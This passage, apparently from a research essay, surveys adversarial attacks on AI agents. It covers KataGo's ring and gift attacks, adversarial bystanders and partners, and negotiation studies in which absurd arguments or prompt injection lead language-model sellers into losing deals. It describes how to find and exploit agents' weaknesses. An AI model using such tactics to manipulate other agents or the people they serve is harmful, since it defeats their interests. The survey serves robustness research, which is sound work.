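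V(c) is the network's average estimate of KataGo's chances over the positions examined so far after c. π(c) is the probability that the network gives the move before any search. S is the number of positions already examined from a given point on, and α sets how widely to explore. On the opponent's turns, the search uses the same idea to look for the move that is worst for KataGo.

Suppose the network rates the ring as safe, so every move looks equally good. V then makes no difference, and the search divides its visits in proportion to π. A move with a probability of 0.1 under π gets about a tenth of the visits. If the capture lies at the end of eight such moves, the search reaches it about once in 100 million visits, so even a search of 10 million would probably miss it. A real search changes how it divides its visits, but only once it finds a sequence of moves that turns out badly.

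An expert picked ten positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits, each showing its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of them. But those losses were to an earlier adversary that had trained only against modest look-ahead. The final adversary had trained against up to 131,072 visits, and it set its traps further in advance. In a sample of 25 games that it won against KataGo at 10 million visits, the capture came about 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win, compared with 6.4 moves in a sample of 25 games with less look-ahead. Wang and colleagues then took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1 million visits and gave it a billion visits on each. It chose a losing move in all five.

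More look-ahead therefore made KataGo harder to beat, and the adversary's win rate fell, but the adversary could adapt with less computation than KataGo needed for the extra look-ahead. Changes to KataGo's training have had a similar result so far. Tseng and colleagues trained a new ring attack that won 56% of games against a May 2024 version at 65,536 visits.

### Other programs and human imitators

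The adversary was fitted closely to KataGo and won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other programs that play better than people. These rates are low partly because it still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves. In a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, an online essay about the result, one of the attack's developers points out that a player who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked human would rank among the top 250, while this adversary loses to weak amateurs.

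People used the attack against other Go programs more successfully than the adversary did. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the research team, studied the adversary's games and learned to build the rings without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo program then available on a public Go server, and beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. Pelrine even won after giving the program nine free stones at the start, although a human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), the team's account for general readers, contrasts this with 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists five leading programs besides KataGo with the same weakness: ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero,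 Sai, Golaxy and FineArt.

The novice who beat the adversary won by 36.5 points with black and 65.5 with white. The comparison is a little unfair, because the adversary predicted the novice's moves as if KataGo were making them. Still, it had also done badly against some older versions of KataGo, so it would probably have lost even with better predictions. David Wu, who created KataGo, told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

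### Was the mistake about the opponent or about the board?

KataGo may have lost these games because it was unprepared for an opponent that played senselessly. It had trained only against itself, and its search rarely explored moves that it wouldn't have made. If so, it needed a better opponent model. Another possible explanation is that KataGo misjudges rings of stones, regardless of who builds them or how they arise.

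These interpretations make different predictions about a position with no history. Wang and colleagues built such a position by hand, with a ring in it, then broke the ring by swapping the colours of two neighbouring stones. The swap didn't change the score, the best next moves or which stones were safe, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. The same happened with a position from one of Pelrine's games. Inside the network, the difference was clearest in a few parts of the 26th layer, and it disappeared when they altered a position whose ring was already broken. No opponent had made these changes during a game, so the error lies in how KataGo evaluates the board.

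Wu offers a likely mechanism in the discussion under *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network passes information only between neighbouring points, one step per layer. To count a group's liberties, it could pass the total from one side of each stone to the neighbour on the other side. This works for a line or a branching shape. In a ring, the totals can travel all the way round to where they started, so the network counts the same liberties two or three times and a group in danger looks very safe. A correct method would have to keep track of which stones had already been counted. The network had little to gain from learning one, since by Wu's estimate large vulnerable rings occur naturally in fewer than one game in 1,000.

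Wu was over 70% confident in the broad explanation. The part about neighbouring points now looks incomplete, because Tseng and colleagues trained a differently built network that doesn't have this restriction, and it also loses to rings. The rarity of rings in training remains a good explanation for both networks' losses.

The expectation of a sensible opponent therefore hurt KataGo mainly during training, where it determined which positions the program trained on, rather than during the game. An accurate description of its opponent as a beginner who played absurd moves would have been a reason for even more confidence. KataGo failed to detect that its ring of stones was about to be captured.

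A very early version of KataGo resisted some attacks that beat later versions. When the expert looked at those games, this version had made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was far ahead, and some of them happened to save the group. It didn't seem to recognize the danger any better than the later versions did. The stronger versions had learned not to waste moves this way, which is correct when a player can judge the opponent's threats. Caution can thus protect an agent from an unrecognized fault, though it makes the agent play somewhat worse in ordinary games.

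### Attacks since 2025

Later work has looked for faster ways to find such faults and has moved on to games with more than two sides. In the original method, the adversary learns only whether it won, which gives it very little information. In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) had the language model GPT-4o write more detailed rewards. GPT-4o proposed four at a time, a short training run tested each one, and GPT-4o built on the best in the next round, with four rounds being enough. A further stage trained the adversary to focus on moments when a mistake would harm the victim most.

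| Game | Win/loss reward only | Full new method |
|---|---|---|
| Runner and blocker | 51% | 85% |
| Sumo | 37% | 65% |
| Penalty shoot-out | 68% | 91% |
| Car merging onto a motorway | 33% | 60% |

These figures are the attacks' success rates. The improvement in the runner's game is probably smaller than it looks, because Gleave and colleagues had reached 86% there with the simple reward. The sumo reward also gives the adversary credit for standing upright and controlling the ring, so some of its extra wins may come from better wrestling. The evidence for critical moments is stronger. When Jiang and colleagues made the runner act randomly at randomly chosen moments, its failure rate rose only from 52% to 57%. The same number of random actions at the moments their method had identified raised it to 79%.

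An adversary may not need to take part in the victim's game. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained bystanders in the strategy game StarCraft II and in a driving simulator. The bystanders belong to neither side and don't fight, but they move in the same space. They don't have access to the victims' rewards, so they were trained with rewards for when the victims took damage or were delayed in their task. The victims' win rate fell from 95% to 8% in a battle between two teams of eight soldiers, and their success rate fell from 100% to 12% on a simulated motorway.

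Peng and colleagues also trained bystanders with an older type of reward, which helps show how much harm extra bodies might do just by being in the way. Those bystanders lowered the win rate by only about 20 points in the eight-soldier battle and 25 on the motorway, compared with 80 and 90 for the new type, so presence alone can't explain the difference. In the hardest battle they tried, however, both types lowered it by about 90 points, so a team that is already at its limit may be easy to upset. They also mention that making one member of a cooperating team act at random can greatly increase the team's failures. Odd behaviour alone seems to be a bigger danger to a team that relies on each member than it was to the runner.

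Finding faults is also difficult in cooperative games, because an adversary trained to minimise the reward it shares with a partner will sabotage the task. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a game where two agents earn rewards by collecting coins of the same colour. A plain adversary kept every victim's reward at zero by collecting no coins. Since no partner could have done better, the result gives no information about the victims.

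Their solution is to require adversaries to be rational in a weak sense, meaning that the adversary's strategy must be a best response to at least one strategy a partner could play. To enforce this, they train the adversary with a partner in a separate copy of the game. The adversary learns only to work well with that partner, while the partner adjusts its behaviour so that the habits the adversary picks up will fail with the victim. In a two-player zero-sum game the restriction changes nothing, because doing the most damage to the victim is already a best response to the victim's strategy.

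Lauffer and colleagues tried the method in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen. A victim trained by self-play scored 240 with a copy of itself and 4.6 with the adversary. The victim relied on both cooks moving around each other clockwise. The adversary went anticlockwise, so each cook waited for the other to move and they cooked hardly any food. Going anticlockwise would have worked if both cooks had done it, so the victim failed because its training had never required it to adapt to a partner that didn't go clockwise.

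## Experiments with language-model agents

KataGo and the Overcooked agents learned only from games with copies of themselves. A language model learns mainly from text that people wrote, so its training includes plenty of foolish and eccentric behaviour. It may still predict that people will reason better than they do, as GPT-4o did when Liu, Geng and colleagues asked it about people's choices between gambles. An opponent can also try to talk a language model into a bad move, a danger that a Go program doesn't face.

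### Guessing against students

In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had five language models play the guessing game. They copied 16 settings from five earlier studies of human players. The settings differed in the target, the number of players and the description of the opponents. Each model answered 50 times in each setting, for a total of 4,000 answers. The researchers never showed the models any results, so every answer was a first guess.

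Two of the settings come from Nagel's experiment with students.

| | Target is half the average | Target is two thirds of the average |
|---|---|---|
| **Students' average guess** | 27.05 | 36.73 |
| **Winning number, roughly** | 13.5 | 24.5 |
| GPT-4o | 20.42 | 22.01 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.58 | 22.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.72 | 16.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.17 | 14.86 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.00 | 2.80 |

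Every model guessed lower than the students did. Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that language models tend to treat their competitors as more sophisticated than human players do.

A model overrates its opponents only if it guesses below the winning number, which is itself well below what most people choose because it is a fraction of the average. In the two-thirds game, the GPT models missed the winning number by less than 3 points, and Llama missed it by almost 22. In the other game, the GPT models guessed too high. GPT-4o's guess of 20.42 would have been right if the students had averaged about 41, so it expected less reasoning than the students showed.

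The same check works in two more settings with 18 players. First-year students averaged 29.31 and people at game theory conferences averaged 18.98, so the winning numbers were about 19.5 and 12.7. Across all four settings, 11 of the 20 model averages were below the winning number and nine were above it. Only Llama was too low every time. The other four models all guessed too high against the first-year students.

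GPT-4o's accuracy in the two-thirds game may also be partly due to luck. It gave nearly the same answer in both of Nagel's games, although the winning numbers were 11 points apart. In addition, 22 is the well-known level-2 answer to the two-thirds game.

The instructions make Llama's low guesses harder to interpret. Alekseenko and colleagues told each model that it belonged to the same group as its opponents and had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence. A model that can work out the equilibrium and applies this description literally should predict that its opponents will work it out too. Llama's explanations are consistent with that, since its reasoning reached 0 in 487 of 800 answers, compared with 54 of 800 for GPT-4o. The experiment can't show whether Llama guessed low because it overrates students or because it followed the description in the prompt.

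Small changes in wording also had large effects. When Alekseenko and colleagues replaced words in the prompt with synonyms, GPT-4o mini's average guess in the two-thirds game rose from 22.24 to 33.52, and Gemini's fell from 14.86 to 7.46. They consider their results robust because the models mostly kept the same order and still responded to the different settings in the same way. But the models' predictions about students are not very stable if they shift this much when only the wording changes.

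### Adjusting to the opponent described

The models changed their guesses when the description suggested weaker opponents. One pair of settings used the cognitive reflection test, a set of short puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Claude's average guess was 8.48 against high scorers and 27.88 against low scorers. Gemini's averages were 0.38 and 24.92. Claude also guessed much higher against angry opponents than against calm ones, which agrees with the original finding that anger makes people reason less well in this game.

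These models can allow for a poor reasoner if told they are facing one, although here the model may also have been imitating one itself.

The models did worse when the description of the opponent didn't matter. In 500 explanations for the two-player game, they never pointed out that 0 can't be beaten, whatever the opponent picks. Against a first-year student, their average guesses ranged from about 19 to 26. They tried to predict the opponent even though they didn't need to, much like the students in Grosskopf and Nagel's experiments with the same game.

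In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) removed the line about equal skills and varied only the type of opponent. Kim asked 28 models to play against humans, other AI models, and AI models "like you", with 50 answers for each. Twenty-one of the models guessed differently against humans than against AIs, with a median guess of 20 against humans and 0 against other AIs.

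The winning number is two-thirds of the average guess, so a guess of 20 is right if people average 30. In earlier experiments, average guesses among students and chess players ranged from 29.31 to 36.73, so the winning number would have been between 19.5 and 24.5. These models guessed as if people reason about as much as they actually do, or slightly more.

The models that guessed 0 against other AIs overrated their opponents. Some of the older models in Kim's sample guessed 22, 33 or 50 against other AIs. In a group of all 28 models, those three guesses alone would put the winning number at 2.5 or more, so a guess of 3 would beat 0. Some students in Barak and Costa-Gomes's experiment made the same mistake by choosing 0 against two chatbots that both chose 50.

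Kim interprets the difference between opponents as a sign of self-awareness. A simpler explanation is that models have learned the common association between computers and perfect logic. Either way, changing one phrase in the prompt moved the typical guess by 20 points. An adversary could exploit this by lying about what it is.

### Bigger models and lower guesses

Alekseenko and colleagues also ran five older Llama models with different numbers of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

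| Parameters | Average guess in Nagel's two-thirds game |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 53.00 |
| 3 billion | 38.72 |
| 8 billion | 42.50 |
| 70 billion | 34.08 |
| 405 billion | 17.66 |

They describe the larger models as "smarter" because their guesses are closer to the equilibrium. Against these students, a lower guess is better only down to about 24.5. The 405-billion-parameter model guessed 7 points too low, though it was still the closest of the five. Llama 4 Maverick, a later model, missed by three times as much in the same direction. With angry opponents, the trend with size reverses, and the average guess rose from about 26 for the smallest model to about 40 for the two largest.

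In the working draft *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) studied one family more closely, running six Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, at several levels of randomness. Larger models generally guessed lower, with two exceptions. The 3-billion model guessed about 1 when its parameters were stored in a compressed four-bit form, but about 45 in an eight-bit form. The largest model always answered 44.44, perhaps because it began the standard elimination argument and stopped after two steps, but Teo did not look for the cause.

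### Changing course during play

A wrong first guess matters less if the agent corrects it, but Teo argues that language models don't make this correction. In Teo's account, training ties a level of reasoning to a type of game, and the model keeps using that level whatever happens in later rounds.

The evidence comes from a game with four players and ten rounds. Each player starts a round with 20 tokens and can put any number of them into a common pot. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 to each of the four players, so for each token contributed, the contributor loses 0.6 but the group receives 1.6. People typically begin by giving about half their tokens and then give less over time. In the data Teo used for comparison, their contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round. Models of every size kept their contributions level or raised them slightly. When Teo told the largest model which round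 was the last, it still gave its usual amount in nearly every condition, although it could no longer gain anything by encouraging the others.

This evidence is weaker than it seems, because each group consisted of copies of the same model. If the others kept giving steadily, a player had no reason to change what it gave. When Teo instead told the largest model what the others had given on average and asked for a reply, it gave 0.5 to 0.7 tokens more for each extra token from the others, about as much as people do. The model could therefore respond to others' behaviour, but had little to respond to in its group. The last-round test doesn't have this problem. However, Teo cites a benchmark in which more capable models did stop contributing at the end, and suggests that the ability appears in models larger than those in the study.

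Newer models do better at matching an opponent's depth of reasoning, at least when they know that depth. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) designed games in which each level of reasoning leads to a different choice. In one, each player picks a whole number from 50 to 70 and receives that amount. A player whose number is exactly 2 below the other's gets a bonus of 24, and one whose number is exactly 1 below gets 8. A player who doesn't think about the opponent picks 70. The best reply to 70 is 68, the best reply to 68 is 66, and so on.

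Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. When they told the models how deeply the opponent reasoned, three of the four chose the exact best reply in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game. Claude did so in only 41% to 54% because it usually stopped reasoning one step too early.

They then withheld this description and let the models look up 30 of the opponent's past choices. Accuracy stayed between 80% and 91% in the game above, but fell to between 10% and 18% in an auction where losers also pay their bids, and to below 3% in a game of competing demands. Models were more accurate when their written reasoning included what the opponent expected them to do.

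An opponent who didn't reason at all was among the hardest for the models to play against. In their written reasoning, the models correctly predicted how this opponent would play, but they then reasoned several steps further and made a choice suited to a cleverer opponent. Against someone who picks 70, choosing 68 earns 92. A player who reasons three steps too far chooses 62 and earns 62, less than the 70 it would get by not reasoning at all.

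A wrong prediction is sometimes harmless. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) describes repeated games in which a player can cooperate or defect. A model identified a random opponent only 26% of the time but still played near-optimally, scoring 0.87 out of 1, because defecting every time is the best reply to a random player and the model already tended to defect when unsure. Correct identification mattered much more against tit for tat, a strategy that copies the other player's last move, because the best reply to it is to cooperate. Likewise, in the three-door example, guarding A is right against a random attacker even if the defender misidentifies the attacker.

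*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that reasoning models should learn. If an agent updates its beliefs from past play and increasingly chooses good replies given those beliefs, its play approaches a best response in the long run. Zhang and Sarkar's results cast some doubt on the second assumption, since their models sometimes had the right belief and chose the wrong reply. The guarantee also applies only in the long run, so it is of little use against an adversary who needs to fool the agent only once.

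### Strange arguments in a coffee-bean market

An adversary in a negotiation can use arguments as well as moves. *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, a Microsoft Research study by Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026), tested whether absurd arguments could make a language model accept a deal that was bad for it.

The test is a market with one seller and one buyer, both language models. The seller has ten coffee beans and values each at $4. The buyer has $30 and values each bean at $8. Any price between $4 and $8 per bean leaves both better off. Over five turns, they can make offers and counteroffers, accept, or walk away.

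A loss is a deal that leaves an agent worse off than walking away. The seller makes a loss at any price below $4 per bean. If it sells all ten beans at $2 each, it receives $20 for beans it values at $40.

When Huang and colleagues asked a language model for hostile negotiating tactics, it produced familiar ones, such as opening with an extreme price or appealing to authority. To get stranger tactics, they gave the model a Wikipedia article and asked for ideas based on it. They did this with 2,500 articles, many unrelated to trade, and got about 12 tactics from each, or roughly 30,000 in total.

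An article about Aboriginal Australians mentions populations that rising seas cut off from the mainland. It led to a buyer who warned that the seller was stranded on "Zero Cash Island" and offered $5 as a rescue boat. An article about neural networks led to a buyer whose wallet "mathematically cannot" pay more than $3 per bean. Other buyers cited a Geneva Coffee Convention that caps the price at $2, or said that a random number generator had set their offer and they couldn't override it.

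Some of these are absurd versions of Schelling's idea that a bargainer can gain by giving up the power to concede. A buyer who says its wallet is stuck at $3, for example, is claiming that it can't offer more. This works only if the other side prefers a bad deal to no deal. The seller values the beans at $4, so it should refuse $3 even if the wallet story is true. A buyer who claims that a climate crisis will soon make the beans worthless is instead disputing the seller's valuation. If the seller believed that claim, selling at $2 would be sensible.

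| Seller | Runs in which the seller took a loss |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2% |
| GPT-5 | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.1% |

The buyer was always GPT-5 (specifically GPT-5.1). Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, sometimes gave away nearly everything it had. For comparison, when Huang and colleagues ran GPT-5 against itself 1,000 times without strategy prompts, neither side ever took a loss.

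### What the comparison leaves open

The difference for GPT-5 is probably not chance. If its true loss rate without strategies were also 0.5%, the probability of no losses in 1,000 runs would be less than 1%. Huang and colleagues give no such baseline for the other two sellers, and Qwen3-4B may often lose money even to a polite buyer who says nothing strange. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) cites two studies from 2024 in which language models accepted offers that were plainly worse than their alternatives.

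The bigger problem is that the baseline buyer had no strategy. It differed from the whimsical buyers in its arguments and probably also in its prices. Many of the whimsical strategies tell the buyer to insist on $2 or $3. If the baseline buyer never offered so little, the seller had no chance to accept a losing offer. Isolating the effect of absurdity would require a buyer who demands the same low price just as stubbornly but gives an ordinary reason or none. Huang and colleagues say that the sellers held firm against ordinary pressure tactics, but they give no loss rates for those tactics.

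Ordinary and whimsical tactics also overlap. Citing an invented treaty is still an appeal to authority, and claiming a climate emergency is a familiar way to apply pressure, though the subject is unusual.

An average over thousands of runs is also a poor measure of how dangerous the best strategies are. A loss rate of 0.5% could mean that one strategy in 200 works every time, or that every strategy works once in 200 tries. In the first case, a buyer could find the winning argument by practising against a copy of the seller and then use it in every deal, like the Go adversary. In the second, practice wouldn't help. Repeating the successful strategies would show which case is true.

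### Why a seller might give in

Huang and colleagues suggest that whimsical arguments work because they are out of distribution. A model's training text reflects the tricks that work on people. Human raters then teach the model what counts as a threat, and human testers probe it with attacks they can imagine. Arguments too silly to fool a person are therefore rare at every stage. The model has no learned response to them, and its general training to be helpful leads it to go along with the story.

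This is plausible but untested. In Gleave and colleagues' experiments with robots, unfamiliarity alone wasn't enough to defeat the runner, and the same may be true of language-model agents.

Language models may simply be too ready to follow instructions. MIT Sloan (2026), the business school of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that one of the agents most successful at claiming value in a tournament between AI negotiators used prompt injection. The agent put instructions in its messages for the other model to follow, trying to make it reveal private information. Prompt injection is a well-known attack, so its success can't come from novelty. But Huang and colleagues found in earlier work that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to such attacks in a simulated market, so this weakness varies from model to model.

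A third possibility is that models know what a deal is worth but fail to act on it. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues had language models bargain over several issues at once. Models told about the other side's preferences described them accurately and early in their reasoning, but did not reliably get better deals. The opening offers largely determined the final agreements. Requiring a model to state what it wanted in return before each concession made individual turns look more strategic but did not make the final agreements more efficient. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) likewise describes gaps between what models observe, what they believe and what they do.

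Cosentino and colleagues' finding about opening offers can be true even if models resist extreme opening prices, because the coffee-bean study counts only deals below $4. If an extreme opening offer pushes a seller down to $4.10, the seller gives up almost all of its possible profit but takes no loss, so the study doesn't count the deal.

These explanations predict different results if a buyer asks for the same bad price in different ways.

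| Explanation | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar arguments | Absurd reasons work better than ordinary ones |
| Readiness to follow instructions | Claims phrased as rules or commands work best, odd or not |
| Knowledge that doesn't guide action | The seller states its $4 value correctly and accepts less |
| Weak bargaining in general | Persistence works with any reason or none |

### Poor deals without any trickery

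Huang and colleagues promised a further study of whether agents can resist such tactics. Five days later, Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026) examined this question in three newer models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and in the older GPT-4.1. Each model acted for a user in two kinds of task, buying a product and scheduling a meeting. The other party was always Gemini 3 Flash.

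The benchmark measures how much of the available benefit the agent wins for its user. For a buyer, the score is

(buyer's limit − price) / (buyer's limit − seller's limit).

If the buyer would pay up to $100 and the seller would accept $60, a price of $98 scores 0.05 and a price of $70 scores 0.75. In the scheduling tasks, the score depends on how much the user likes the chosen time, and the other party ranks the times in exactly the opposite order.

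Nearly all the purchases went through, but at prices that left the user with almost no benefit. All four models scored at or near zero against sellers who used no special tactics. GPT-4.1 failed to gather information or push for a better price in 95% of purchases. The three newer models usually negotiated, but still got a poor deal in about 90% of purchases. They did better with meetings, but the average result was closer to what the other party wanted.

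Microsoft Research also instructed the models to consult every information source and push for the best possible outcome. This raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.12 in purchases and 0.21 in scheduling, while GPT-4.1's score barely changed. Training may help more. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) reports that models with 4 billion parameters performed nearly as well as much larger GPT models after being trained on such tasks.

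The researchers then introduced hostile opponents, some using carefully designed strategies and others whimsical ones. In scheduling, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused these opponents with any regularity. The other three models' scores fell substantially when they went along with a hostile request. In purchases, the models refused more often, and when they negotiated, their scores were about as low as against ordinary sellers.

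That last result doesn't mean that the models were robust, because a score near zero can't fall much further. Paying more than the user's limit also counts as winning none of the benefit, so the measure can't distinguish a bad deal from the outright losses that Huang and colleagues counted. Microsoft Research reports results for designed and whimsical tactics together, so the benchmark doesn't show whether absurdity has any effect beyond that of ordinary pressure.

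It does make the general weakness a stronger explanation. In an earlier simulated market, according to Microsoft Research, agents accepted the first proposal they received up to 93% of the time. An adversary could exploit that tendency without a story about rising seas.

These tests used models from 2025 and early 2026. The exact rates are a poor guide to later models, since even within the coffee-bean study the worst seller lost more than 80 times as often as the best.

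### Simulating the other negotiator

If models describe an opponent well but choose badly, one remedy is to make their choices depend more on the description. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in repeated negotiations in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*. In the main game, an item costs the seller 43 and the buyer can pay up to 63, so they bargain over how to split the difference of 20.

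The first experiment tested whether models improve without help. Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiated 20 times, with a record of all their earlier deals. In most pairings of instructions, the rewards in the last five deals were about the same as in the first five. This supports Teo's claim that models don't revise their play, this time with a more capable model and opponents that followed different instructions.

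A single fixed style could not replace adaptation either. Liu and colleagues tried seven sets of instructions, including "cunning", "desperate" and "fully rational", and none was best against all the others. They also proved that no strategy in these games is a best response to every opponent.

The method adapts fictitious play to conversation, where the agent can't just count past moves because exact sentences rarely recur.

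1. A second model reads the record of past deals, summarises how the opponent tends to behave and then plays the opponent's part.
2. The agent drafts several different strategies, normally five, and writes a next message for each.
3. It plays out the rest of the negotiation after each message, with the second model giving the opponent's replies.
4. It sends the message that led to the highest simulated reward.

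The method improved results for Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3. It beat every alternative in the table in 11 of 12 comparisons across two games and both roles. The gains were largest for Qwen3 and much smaller for Claude in the buyer–seller game. Letting a model think longer before replying sometimes gave worse results than no extra thinking. Asking one model to do all the steps within its own reasoning usually helped less than running the simulation separately.

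This should also protect a seller in the coffee-bean market, if walking away is one of the options. The simulation would show a loss from accepting $3 for a bean worth $4, however charming the argument for accepting. Huang and colleagues' sellers had the same numbers, but nothing required them to calculate the loss.

The weak point is the simulated opponent, and Liu and colleagues prove a limit on how far a poor one can distort the agent's estimates. For each of the opponent's turns, let ε be the largest gap between the real and predicted probability of any set of replies. If rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a plan's simulated value differs from its true value by at most the sum of the ε's over the opponent's remaining turns. With five turns left and an error of 0.05 at each, an estimate can be off by up to 0.25. The agent might overrate a bad plan and underrate a good one by that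 much, so it could choose a plan whose true value is up to 0.5 below that of the best one.

An adversary can make ε large by behaving one way while the agent collects its record and another way afterwards. If the two patterns have nothing in common, ε is 1 at every turn and the limit is uninformative. Liu and colleagues tested opponents that adapted from deal to deal, including some that used other researchers' learning methods, and their agent still came out ahead. But those opponents were trying to get better deals, not to corrupt the simulation.

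Such deception could be easier because the second model is instructed to predict a reaction that favours the agent when it is uncertain how the opponent would react. This encourages the agent to try new approaches, which is useful against an ordinary opponent. But bizarre behaviour by an opponent creates the same uncertainty, and the agent would then plan for a favourable reaction.

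## Experiments in training agents against odd opponents

An agent that relies on simulating its opponent is vulnerable when the simulation is wrong, and bizarre opponents are hard to simulate. Another approach is to train the agent against bizarre opponents until it stops losing to them. This nearly always works against the adversary used in training. To test whether it also works against others, researchers freeze the improved agent and train a new adversary against it.

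### A second adversary for the runner

Gleave and colleagues tried the simplest form of this training on the runner that kept falling over when a blocker writhed on the ground. They fine-tuned the runner, training its finished network further against that blocker. The blocker's win rate fell from almost nine games in ten to about one in ten.

Gleave and colleagues then froze the retrained runner and repeated the attack with a second adversary, which won at least as often as the first. The first adversary had made the runner fall without touching it, while the second lay where the runner would trip over it. They count this as partial progress, because a strange posture alone no longer seemed to make the runner fall. The second adversary also beat the original runner, so the new weakness probably existed before the retraining, and the first attack had found an easier one to exploit.

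Peng and colleagues, who used bystanders to disrupt other agents' games, tested a more elaborate defence called PATROL. It is meant to balance resisting attacks with playing well, and its theory assumes a two-player zero-sum game. In a small StarCraft II battle, the defended agent won 82% of the time under attack. Its win rate fell to 38% when they retrained the adversaries and changed their number at the same time, so retraining may account for only part of the fall.

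### Teaching KataGo about rings

One repair can't show whether repeated repairs would eventually remove all of an agent's weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues studied this question in Go. They expected robustness to be easier to achieve there than in most settings because Go programs are far stronger than people, an adversary can only make legal moves, and the ring attack is simple enough to explain to a novice in a few minutes.

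KataGo's developers had already started on a defence in December 2022, when they set 0.08% of its self-play games to begin from positions with rings of stones. They wrote the first positions by hand and later added others that Go players had found online, raising the share to a few tenths of a percent. Two copies of KataGo played on from each position, so the network had to learn both to capture a ring and to save one.

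The original adversary never beat the program trained this way. Tseng and colleagues then resumed the adversary's training against the defended program, and its win rate rose from 0 to 92%. The retrained adversary needed only a slightly different ring, and its extra training took 8% of the computing used for the defence.

The researchers also trained an adversary starting from an early version of the original one, before it had learned to build rings. This adversary learned to exploit a different fault, using what they call the gift attack.

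1. The adversary arranges the stones so that one of its groups is dead, meaning that KataGo can capture it.
2. KataGo plays a pointless stone that lets the adversary capture two of its stones.
3. The adversary captures them.
4. KataGo needs to take one stone back, but that would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid.
5. The adversary's dead group comes back to life.

KataGo had trained under the rule against repetition, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule currently forbids. The two stones would have gained it nothing even without the rule. The attack won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, well above the 64 at which Tseng and colleagues consider this version superhuman. The attack worked less well when KataGo looked further ahead.

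In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from the gift attack and a newer ring attack to its training. Three months later, the program still lost most of its games to another ring adversary, which built a larger, oblong ring.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

A fixed set of positions covers only known attacks, so Tseng and colleagues set up a longer contest, starting with an undefended KataGo and the original adversary.

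1. They trained KataGo until it stopped improving against the latest adversary. That adversary was the opponent in 18% of the games, and KataGo played itself in the rest so that it wouldn't forget ordinary Go.
2. They froze KataGo and trained the adversary against it, until the adversary won most games or used up its computing budget.
3. They repeated both steps, for nine rounds in all.

KataGo usually learned to win more than 95% of games against the latest adversary when it examined 256 positions per move. It also kept beating the older adversaries, because its training data still included games against them. But it rarely won every game, even though these adversaries play very poor Go.

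The ninth adversary still beat the final program, winning 42% of games even when the program examined 65,536 positions per move. The adversaries from three earlier rounds had done badly, which made the programs from those rounds look safe. The ninth adversary beat those programs too, so Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had merely become stuck during training.

The ninth adversary had trained throughout the contest, so Tseng and colleagues also trained one that had not played against any of the intermediate programs. They started it from the same early stage that had led to the gift attack. It independently developed a ring attack and won 81% of games at 512 positions per move. Training it took less than 5% of the computing used to train the program it beat.

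The rings from different rounds look like minor variations to a person, and one is as easy to escape as another. The program apparently learned each variation separately, possibly because a ring can meet the groups around it in very many ways, and each adversary needs only one that the program still misjudges.

### A different network

Tseng and colleagues' last defence was to replace KataGo's network, which passes information only between neighbouring points, with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer lets distant parts of the board exchange information directly. The program they built around it trained only on games against itself and won two of its three games against professional players.

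The original ring adversary had never played this program before but still won 2.5% of games against it. After further training, the adversary won 78%, even though the program examined 65,536 positions per move. The transformer also misjudged rings on small 11-by-11 boards.

The table gives the results of the fresh or retrained adversaries. The two results for the retrained ring attack on the December 2023 program also appear in *Beyond the Board*, the research team's account for general readers, or in the original paper.

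| Defended program | Adversary | Positions examined per move | Adversary wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Newcomer | 512 | 81% |
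| After nine rounds | Newcomer | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer program | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

### What the defences bought

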